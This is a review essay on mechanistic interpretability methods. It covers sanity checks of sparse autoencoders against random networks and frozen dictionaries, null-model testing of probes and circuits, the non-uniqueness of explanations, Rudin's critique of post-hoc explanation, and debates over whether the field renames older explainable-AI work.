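A random network still starts from the same vector every time "Stark" appears. A latent that picks up this vector reliably detects the word, and its explanation is easy to write and check. The noise control removes that consistency, so its scores fall to chance.

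Random weights can preserve superposition too. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The same few features are active, but they now point in new directions, which an autoencoder can learn. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which may add sparse structure of their own. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of a small random network were fairly easy to encode sparsely even when its inputs were plain noise. They left open which effect matters more in transformers.

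*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the view that much of the structure SAEs find in random networks comes from the text. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, statistical regularities among tokens were visible in the activations both before and after training, and training didn't make the activations more predictable. On this view, the structure an SAE finds in a random network is real, but it is a mistake to attribute it to training. Similarly, the edges in an untrained image network's gradient map are really in the photograph.

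Heap and colleagues acknowledge that two earlier comparisons distinguished trained models from random ones. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better with trained transformers than with random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because rare words often correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. If they are right, the fairest tests of an SAE use properties that can't be identified from any single token.

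Reproducibility may provide another test. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs on a random GPT-2 received high automated scores, but SAEs trained on it from different random starts did not find the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues caution that a latent's recurrence doesn't confirm its supposed meaning.

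### Can an autoencoder recover features that researchers planted?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 feature directions at random in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, which matched the data.

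They tested four designs. TopK keeps the k most active latents for every input, BatchTopK shares a total budget across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched the direction of any latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

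In a more realistic version, some features were active in one input out of 16 and others in one out of about 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The recovery percentages count rare and common features equally, but at these frequencies the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct most of the signal while missing most of the features, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for a rare behaviour.

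TopK's success may also depend on choosing the right k, which nobody knows for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

For a real model, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. A *frozen decoder* keeps its random dictionary directions, and the encoder learns when to use them. A *frozen encoder* keeps its random directions, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder. A *soft-frozen decoder* lets each dictionary direction change, but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

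The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, and autoencoders with 73,728 latents. For interpretability, a language model described each latent and then predicted which passages would activate it. BatchTopK's average accuracy was 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. (The abstract gives 0.87 without naming the baseline.) The other BatchTopK results, averaged over three training runs, were:

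| | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully trained** | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| **Soft-frozen decoder** | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| **Frozen decoder** | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| **Frozen encoder** | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing test trains a linear classifier on the latents that best distinguish examples of a concept, such as positive product reviews. Guessing scores 0.50. The goal of the editing test is to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

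Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, because they take the best baseline for each test. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 in probing, close to the trained SAE's 0.72, but only 0.55 in editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE in editing (0.73 against 0.72), but its probing score with five latents is 0.13 lower. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

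The editing scores also need a baseline. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target but preserves all the other facts. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet scored 0.485 in editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. We can't infer much from this small gap about how good the frozen dictionary is, because neither autoencoder does much better than leaving the model unchanged.

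### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen results are the most striking, but a cosine limit of 0.8 leaves plenty of room to learn. If r is a latent's random starting direction, training can move it to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Training can point u almost straight at the feature and raise the similarity to about 0.6.

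Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so a latent almost certainly can't match the feature exactly, but it can still capture a good deal of information about it. Even when the limit is tightened to 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.31 with the feature. At that limit, the variance explained fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68, while the one-latent probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

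The encoder in this baseline is also fully trainable, and it determines which passages activate a latent. A high interpretability score may therefore come from a well-trained encoder, whatever the dictionary directions are. The frozen encoder is a better null model for a test based on activations, and only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 with it. That is still surprisingly high for random directions, though they are applied to the activations of a trained language model.

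Korznikov and colleagues have some evidence that ordinary SAEs stay close to their starting directions early in training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its dictionary directions had barely moved. They offer this as support for the hypothesis that an SAE's performance comes mostly from small adjustments to a large random dictionary.

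### Better measures and useful controls

If a trained sparse autoencoder and a restricted one get the same score, either they are equally good or the score doesn't measure the difference between them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues add a similar caveat.

Later work has found problems with some measures and evidence for others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that some scores in a standard benchmark get worse as an SAE trains. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses photographs that people have labelled with concepts to compare SAEs trained on the image model CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Its new measures, which match latents to the labelled concepts,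 clearly separated the trained SAEs from both controls, while an older similarity measure scored the untrained SAE higher than the trained ones. The new measures still need independent testing.

A random dictionary is also a useful control for individual claims. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a method that uses SAE latents to detect whether someone has fine-tuned a model on example answers. The signal was about 16 standard deviations from the variation between training runs. It was just as strong with a random dictionary, so the detector's success isn't evidence about the trained SAE's features.

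### Probes on random encoders

Probes had this problem before SAEs did. Researchers found that a probe could read linguistic properties from the activations of a randomized network. One response was the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. It gives each word an arbitrary label that the word keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising words. If the probe does nearly as well on these labels as on real grammatical categories, its accuracy on the real categories may reflect its capacity to memorise.

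*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that first appeared in December 2025, tests probes against random networks more formally. It compares the probe's score on the trained network with its scores on B randomized copies:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network.

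The first experiment used BERT, a text model, and 1,000 film reviews. Probes on every layer predicted whether a review was positive much better than guessing did, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. Even a random network gives "terrible" a consistent vector, and an average over the words of a review can preserve some of that information. This probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. The result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about it, and BERT's advantage over the random versions grew in later layers.

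With parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. This time the randomized copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this share fell to about 38% after the last random layer. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings and, by the last layer, were clearly better than the random ones. The comparison separates what the model's later layers add from the geographic information already in the embeddings, which a comparison with guessing would not do.

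### When the translation does the computing

Causal methods seem safer than probes because they intervene on the network. *Causal abstraction* tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose an *alignment map*, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They then replace a variable's value with the one it takes in a run on another input. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these replacements after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

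A sufficiently flexible map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Suppose the proposed algorithm computes s = x1 + x2 and then outputs min(1, s). A random network never adds its inputs, but its hidden activations may be different for every input. An unrestricted map can use those differences to identify x1 and x2, then add them to get s. To change s, it can select any activation that makes the network produce the required answer. As long as such activations exist, the intervention succeeds every time, even though the addition happens only in the map.

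In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises it as showing that existing causal abstraction methods can produce explanations for random networks. High accuracy with a flexible, non-linear map is therefore weak evidence for an explanation. Allowing only linear maps makes it much harder to produce explanations for random networks, but it assumes that the network stores its variables as directions, so low accuracy might only mean that the network stores the variable in another way.

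### Random networks and rival circuits

Circuits have two natural null models. One is a random selection of components in the same trained network. The gradient methods in the *MIB* benchmark easily beat this baseline, so the performance of their circuits depends on which components they select. The other is a circuit found by the same method in a random network. On a task such as choosing the right name, a random network has almost no preference between names, so a circuit has little behaviour to preserve. A behavioural score therefore protects against some false discoveries. Similarly, when Heap and colleagues tested SAEs, measuring how well the model predicts text after reconstruction made sense only for the trained model, because the random models predicted badly anyway.

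That protection disappears if a researcher asks only whether the circuit reproduces the network's outputs, whatever they are. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" cites work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. It names Claudia Shi and colleagues' *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) as the closest existing example of the statistical testing it recommends.

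Even in a trained network, more than one circuit can pass. Suppose the input X is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy it, and the output is min(1, A + B). If everything outside the circuit is set to 0, a circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one containing both, which is the only complete account, and gives no reason to prefer A or B.

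An extra intervention can distinguish the circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. The circuit with only A makes the same mistake when the researcher sets B to 1 instead. Only the circuit with both components predicts every output correctly. Comparing the network with a random one wouldn't have shown that the smaller circuits were incomplete, because both pathways really exist.

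### The dead salmon proposal

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

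Its remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error. They would then report how well the best explanation fits, how much it varies between datasets and training runs, whether other explanations fit equally well, and how the result compares with a suitable null model. In the example with A and B, a researcher without results from the extra intervention should report all three circuits instead of picking one.

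Choosing the null model is the hardest part because each one tests something different. Randomizing every weight tests whether training mattered. Randomizing everything except the embeddings tests what the later layers add, and randomizing one block of layers tests whether the result depends on that block. A researcher can also rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained model. Many of these controls require no retraining, so they are feasible for large models.

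The paper claims that full randomization leaves no false positives ("dead salmons"), but its test allows up to 5% of random networks to pass at the usual threshold. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses. That seems sensible for browsing SAE latents, as long as nobody later presents the most interesting ones as confirmed findings.

The paper argues that researchers who believe a network implements one particular algorithm, and who see their task as finding it, still need evidence that favors that algorithm over others. Other researchers hope that better methods will solve the problem without a statistical framework, but many improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are statistical controls.

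Passing a randomization test doesn't show that a method has found the right parts of a network, so another approach is to build models whose parts are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that lets only a fixed number of neurons in each MLP layer activate at a time, and proposes these neurons as a reference for testing interpretability methods. The neurons scored 0.866 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.605 for those in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. However, the same kind of score failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones. The case for using the neurons as a reference is stronger where small circuits of them reproduce the model's individual predictions.

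## Does mechanistic interpretability escape the case against explaining black boxes after the fact?

Even a well-tested explanation leaves open why anyone should use a model that needs explaining. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should build models that people can read directly when the decision concerns bail, parole, credit or medical treatment. Her case rests on four premises:

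1. A separate explanation can't match the original model perfectly. If it did, it could replace the model.
2. An explanation may leave out what matters most.
3. An explanation can make people trust a model that hasn't earned it.
4. In these settings a readable model is often just as accurate, so the black box is unnecessary.

### COMPAS and three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race still helped predict them after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model may have used race to compensate for a nonlinear relationship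 that it couldn't represent. A surrogate model can therefore predict another model's outputs well while relying on a variable that the other model doesn't use.

Her example of omission is a pair of saliency maps for one photograph of a husky. The map for "Siberian husky" and the map for "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so neither explains the label. Researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, which she says creates false confidence in both the map and the classifier.

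For accuracy, she points to CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the algorithm produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Their true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries at random, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake.

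Rudin also gives a reason to expect such models elsewhere. Finite data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models the *Rashomon set*. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a readable model.

Her evidence is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, and none of her examples is a large language model. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, interpretable models predicted defaults as well as black boxes did. She also describes image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with learned prototypes, such as the head of a particular sparrow. These classifiers are about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

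Mechanistic interpretability does not rebut the accuracy premise in cases where a readable model predicts as well as a black box. If three rules predict arrests as well as a neural network, even a complete and correct account of the network would be a poor reason to prefer it. The other premises matter most for systems that no readable model can yet replace.

### A third kind of explanation?

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) claim that mechanistic interpretability, as a form of reverse engineering, differs both from building a model that is interpretable by design, such as a decision tree, and from explaining a network post hoc. They say a post-hoc explanation may merely happen to fit the network's behaviour on some inputs. Mechanistic interpretability, they argue, is the search for an explanation that the trained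 network already contains, in the computations it performs on its learned representations.

An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the network. *Explanatory faithfulness* is a stricter standard, which an explanation meets to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The two small networks that compute min(1, x1 + x2) show the difference. On non-negative inputs, network A would be a perfect surrogate for network B but a bad account of how B works, because their hidden neurons compute different things.

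Trained networks differ in the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 recurrent networks that all learned, with 100% accuracy, to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The researchers swapped in activations from other inputs to find the smallest set of hidden units that carries this information. At a 90% success threshold, this set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Different sizes don't prove different algorithms, since one network could spread the same variable over more units than another. But a surrogate fitted to the outputs would be the same for all 30.

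Interventions can also help researchers avoid ProPublica's mistake. A researcher who suspects that a neural network infers race from other information can look for an internal feature that tracks race, alter it and see whether the prediction changes. Changing the weight on race in a surrogate would reveal nothing about the network, because the surrogate isn't part of it.

The case for classifying mechanistic interpretability as a third kind of method is weaker. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) classify sparse autoencoders and causal interventions as post-hoc methods because both analyse a model after training. They accept that interventions are more faithful locally, but say the results are so fine-grained that researchers struggle to combine them into an account of the whole model. Mechanistic interpretability is therefore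 post-hoc in its timing, but it differs from the older methods in what it explains and how it tests the explanation.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong also needs qualifying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a record of every calculation on a given input explains the output exactly. For the network f = 1 − h, that record takes one line, and Rudin would presumably call the network interpretable. For a language model, the record is far too long for anyone to learn from, so a readable account has to leave things out. Her premise therefore applies to reverse-engineering large models, but a true account of part of the computation is still better than a surrogate that identifies the wrong cause.

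### What the substitutes leave out

The risk grows when researchers study a substitute instead of the network. The fully trained sparse autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained 85% of the variance, so the part it missed was typically about 39% (√0.15) as large as the activation's deviation from its average. The part an autoencoder misses can also be essential to the task, as it was for verb agreement in Pythia.

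In attribution graphs, error nodes supply whatever the latents miss, so the replacement model would match the original output exactly even if the latents captured nothing. The match is therefore no evidence of fidelity. Intervening in the original model is a better test, but it covers only the prompts and changes that researchers try. Anyone who uses such a replacement also has to troubleshoot two models, which is one of Rudin's complaints about surrogates.

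Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a better substitute would help. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, so an explanation would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. If an explanation that short could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller. They expect compression to lose the unusual cases, where many of the risks arise.

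The objection is convincing against a short explanation of everything a model does, but less so against an explanation of one mechanism. One sentence can explain how to look up a number in a telephone directory, however long the directory is. Many of a language model's parameters may likewise store facts and special cases that a few general mechanisms use. The account of how GPT-2 small picks a name covers only one kind of sentence, but it led to a correct prediction.

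Even narrow explanations can still fail in unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla in which researchers spent months identifying components that seemed to carry out one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

The level of detail at which a circuit is described creates a further difficulty. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines circuits made of whole components and circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were consistent across inputs, but those for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, so they revealed little about any particular task. The neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied from one input to the next.

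Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply to such worries that how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a safety guarantee. Partial explanations are therefore useful, as long as people don't mistake them for complete ones. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, which extends Rudin's worry about trust to the newer field. A circuit diagram may be more persuasive than a heat map because it appears to show causes.

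### One small network, 45,702 explanations

More than one explanation can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the field's own criteria. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one value. The researchers trained a network small enough that they could check every candidate explanation, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is on.

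A network can compute even a simple function like XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. It could instead check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. Both methods produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. They began by listing the network's possible circuits and running each one with everything else removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label every neuron in each of those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the activations at every step. On average, a circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels.

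Network B shows where the extra labels come from. When its inputs are 0 or 1, its first neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2), outputs 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", or an AND gate if only 2 does. In this network the rest of the computation rules out AND, because (0, 0) and (1, 0) would then have the same labels in the hidden layer but different outputs. In other networks several labels remain possible, and four acceptable labels at each of four neurons give 256 interpretations.

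The researchers also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where their intermediate steps might be. They accepted a match only if intervening on the activations always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Together the two searches produced 45,702 explanations, most incompatible with one another.

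The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

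The circuit search required only correct outputs, so stricter tests would eliminate some of the 85 circuits. Many of the circuits may also differ by only a connection or two. The algorithm search is stronger evidence because it used interventions. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since an explanation with one extra neuron isn't obviously wrong.

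These results weaken Ayonrinde and Jaburi's case that a network has a unique explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that a theory's success in predicting new results would be a miracle if the theory weren't roughly true. By analogy, a mechanistic explanation that predicts the activations at every layer and survives interventions probably matches what the network does. But if two incompatible explanations succeed equally well, their success can't show which one is right. Although the network performs only one series of calculations on each input, people can summarise those calculations with more than one simpler algorithm.

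Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that more than one group of neurons can be enough to produce a behaviour. Such alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less so when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several pathways produced the answer in parallel. In that case the model contains several mechanisms, and a correct account should include them all. Other variation comes from the method used to find the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

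### Does it matter if the explanation isn't unique?

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic reply that an explanation needs only to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

The reply works as long as the rival explanations agree about the effects of whatever the user wants to do. Either explanation can guide the removal of a component equally well if both predict the same effect. But if one locates a dangerous behaviour in a component that the other leaves out, an engineer who trusts the wrong explanation may disable the wrong part.

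*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers a case that could have legal consequences, in which a developer submits a circuit to a regulator as evidence. The study varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and traces how they affect the statement the regulator would receive. It concludes that the evidence is not robust to these choices. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If they had been, like the circuits Bayat Makou and colleagues found when they varied the inputs but kept the task fixed, their differences might have been harmless. A regulator who received only one of the circuits would have no way to know that another reasonable analysis supported a different statement.

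### Building a readable network instead

Rudin's alternative is to build interpretability into the model. Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing them directly changes the result. The oldest designs they describe are additive models, which have the form

F(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

In an additive model, a reader can plot each feature's function separately and see exactly what that feature contributes. But the model can't represent interactions between features. For example, if it matches min(1, x1 + x2) at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must output 2 at (1, 1), where the correct value is 1. Adding a term for the pair that equals −1 when both inputs are 1 corrects this. However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features, and language depends on much larger combinations of words.

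*Concept bottleneck models* first predict a set of named concepts, then use only those concepts to produce the output. For example, a bird classifier might have to choose a species from wing colour and beak shape. The classifier loses accuracy if the set of concepts omits something useful. Some versions recover the accuracy by adding a side channel that carries the missing information directly to the output, but the concepts then no longer explain the whole output. Latents have the same limitation when an error node carries what they leave out.

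A more recent approach keeps the transformer but forces most of its weights to zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares such models with dense ones that predict text about equally well. Across a set of simple tasks, the smallest sufficient circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing a circuit's components from the full sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were also necessary. More accurate circuits required more connections.

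*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. The zeros need no explanation, so people can account for a large share of all the weights. Explaining individual weights doesn't guarantee an explanation of the model, just as knowing every word in a contract doesn't guarantee understanding it.

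Making these models readable reduces their capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes them as retaining only "some" ability to model language. The 16-fold figure doesn't measure how much worse a sparse model would be than a dense one with the same training budget, because the comparison deliberately matched models that predicted text equally well. Gao and colleagues argue that readable designs can now be competitive at scale, but they list reduced expressive power and harder training among the drawbacks. Some of the methods they review have been tested only on small models.

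Rudin proposed that anyone who introduces a black box for an important decision should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. That comparison may be enough to reject a black box for credit scoring, and with a general-purpose language model it would at least show how much less accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Developers who can't accept the drawbacks of a sparse model may still use one to study a dense model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called *bridges* that translate activations between them. Researchers can swap layers between the two models and still get good text predictions. But the sparse model is then a substitute for the dense one, so researchers again have to test whether the two reach their outputs in the same way.

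## Does mechanistic interpretability reinvent explainable AI under new names?

Many of the tools of mechanistic interpretability resemble older ones, and critics accuse the newer field of rediscovering and renaming them. The accusation is hard to assess because researchers use the word "mechanistic" in different ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate representations
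- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals
- **Narrow cultural:** any research by the community that grew up around the Circuits thread and AI safety
- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models

A linguist outside the mechanistic interpretability community who patches attention heads does mechanistic research in the narrow technical sense but not the narrow cultural one. A saliency map made by a member of that community is mechanistic only in the cultural sense. Some researchers want a still narrower technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Most early work would not meet it, including the discovery of induction heads, which doesn't explain how a model recognises a repeating pattern.

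Mechanistic interpretability in the broad cultural sense includes earlier interpretability research, so it can't have reinvented it. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), for example, describes 2019 studies of single neurons as early mechanistic interpretability, although they predate the term. The accusation of reinvention only makes sense against the mechanistic interpretability community.

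### Two communities studying the same models

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and their main conference, ACL, added an interpretability track in 2020. They studied word vectors, attention patterns, single neurons and probes. The rest of machine learning paid more attention to images. Saphra found that papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, were over three times as likely to cite the main computer vision conference as any ACL conference.

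The Circuits researchers came from computer vision and turned to language models in 2021. The people who joined them often came from outside NLP, and many believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed, and its newcomers learned from guides whose reading lists often started with work from 2021 or 2022.

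Academic databases still list little of this work. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found 23 publications from 2024 in the Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" and 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". The first figure is too low because the database leaves out blogs and many relevant papers don't use the term. As the newer community attracted students and grants, NLP researchers increasingly adopted its name for their own work.

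### What the critics object to

The complaints began when the newer community started publishing at academic conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected several from social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a 2023 paper on reading and controlling language models' representations important, but objected that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Shauli Ravfogel said that many of the claims in another work, apart from the autoencoder, had appeared before.

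The most detailed criticism comes from within AI safety. Stephen Casper, in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, argues that the community has "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of research:

- It uses "polysemanticity" and "superposition" for a problem that other researchers had studied as "entanglement" since 2012.
- It presented contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, without discussing the literature on probes.
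- It introduced an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete, with little mention of similar methods. The image classifier AlexNet used a form of such competition in 2012.
- It tries to explain networks by writing equivalent programs, a task much like program synthesis, which specialists already know to be very hard to scale.

Besides missing citations, Casper worries that two groups using different words for the same problem will stop reading each other's work and end up repeating it.

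Superposition is a more specific idea than entanglement, which weakens the case that the two are the same idea. Suppose two features have strengths a and b, and two neurons have activations a + b and a − b. The features are entangled because each neuron responds to both, but half the sum of the activations gives a and half the difference gives b. In superposition there are more features than neurons, and no linear step can recover three independent strengths from two activations. But superposition wasn't a new idea either. Casper cites a 1989 study of how to represent more concepts than there are dimensions, and a 2016 study that described the vectors of ambiguous words as superpositions.

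Some readers of the post thought "reinventing" was too strong a word for the resemblance to program synthesis, and one argued that reframing old ideas is valuable. Casper replied that reframing can be productive, but here the new terms had caused confusion and insularity.

### Six methods and their precedents

The precedents come from several fields. NLP researchers developed probes, and sparse coding began in neuroscience. Others come from explainable AI for images. *Network Dissection* (2017) labels single neurons, *TCAV* (2018) tests how sensitive a classifier is to a concept such as stripes, and *concept relevance propagation* (2022) applies layer-wise relevance propagation to one internal feature at a time.

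| Current name | Earlier work | What is the same | What was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear probes** | Probing classifiers in NLP, from about 2015 | A simple classifier reads a property from activations | Interventions on the direction found, though NLP researchers had begun these by 2018 |
| **Activation patching** | Causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions, both applied to language models in 2020 | An activation from one run replaces its counterpart in another | Tests of single paths and whole circuits |
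| **Concept vectors and steering** | Word-vector arithmetic (2013), TCAV (2018) | A direction stands for a concept | Moving the activation along the direction to change the output |
| **Sparse autoencoders** | Sparse coding (1996), concept extraction by matrix factorisation | A few dictionary entries add up to the data | Very large dictionaries for language-model activations |
| **Automated labelling of neurons and latents** | Network Dissection (2017) | The inputs that activate a unit determine its label | Free-text descriptions that need no labelled images |
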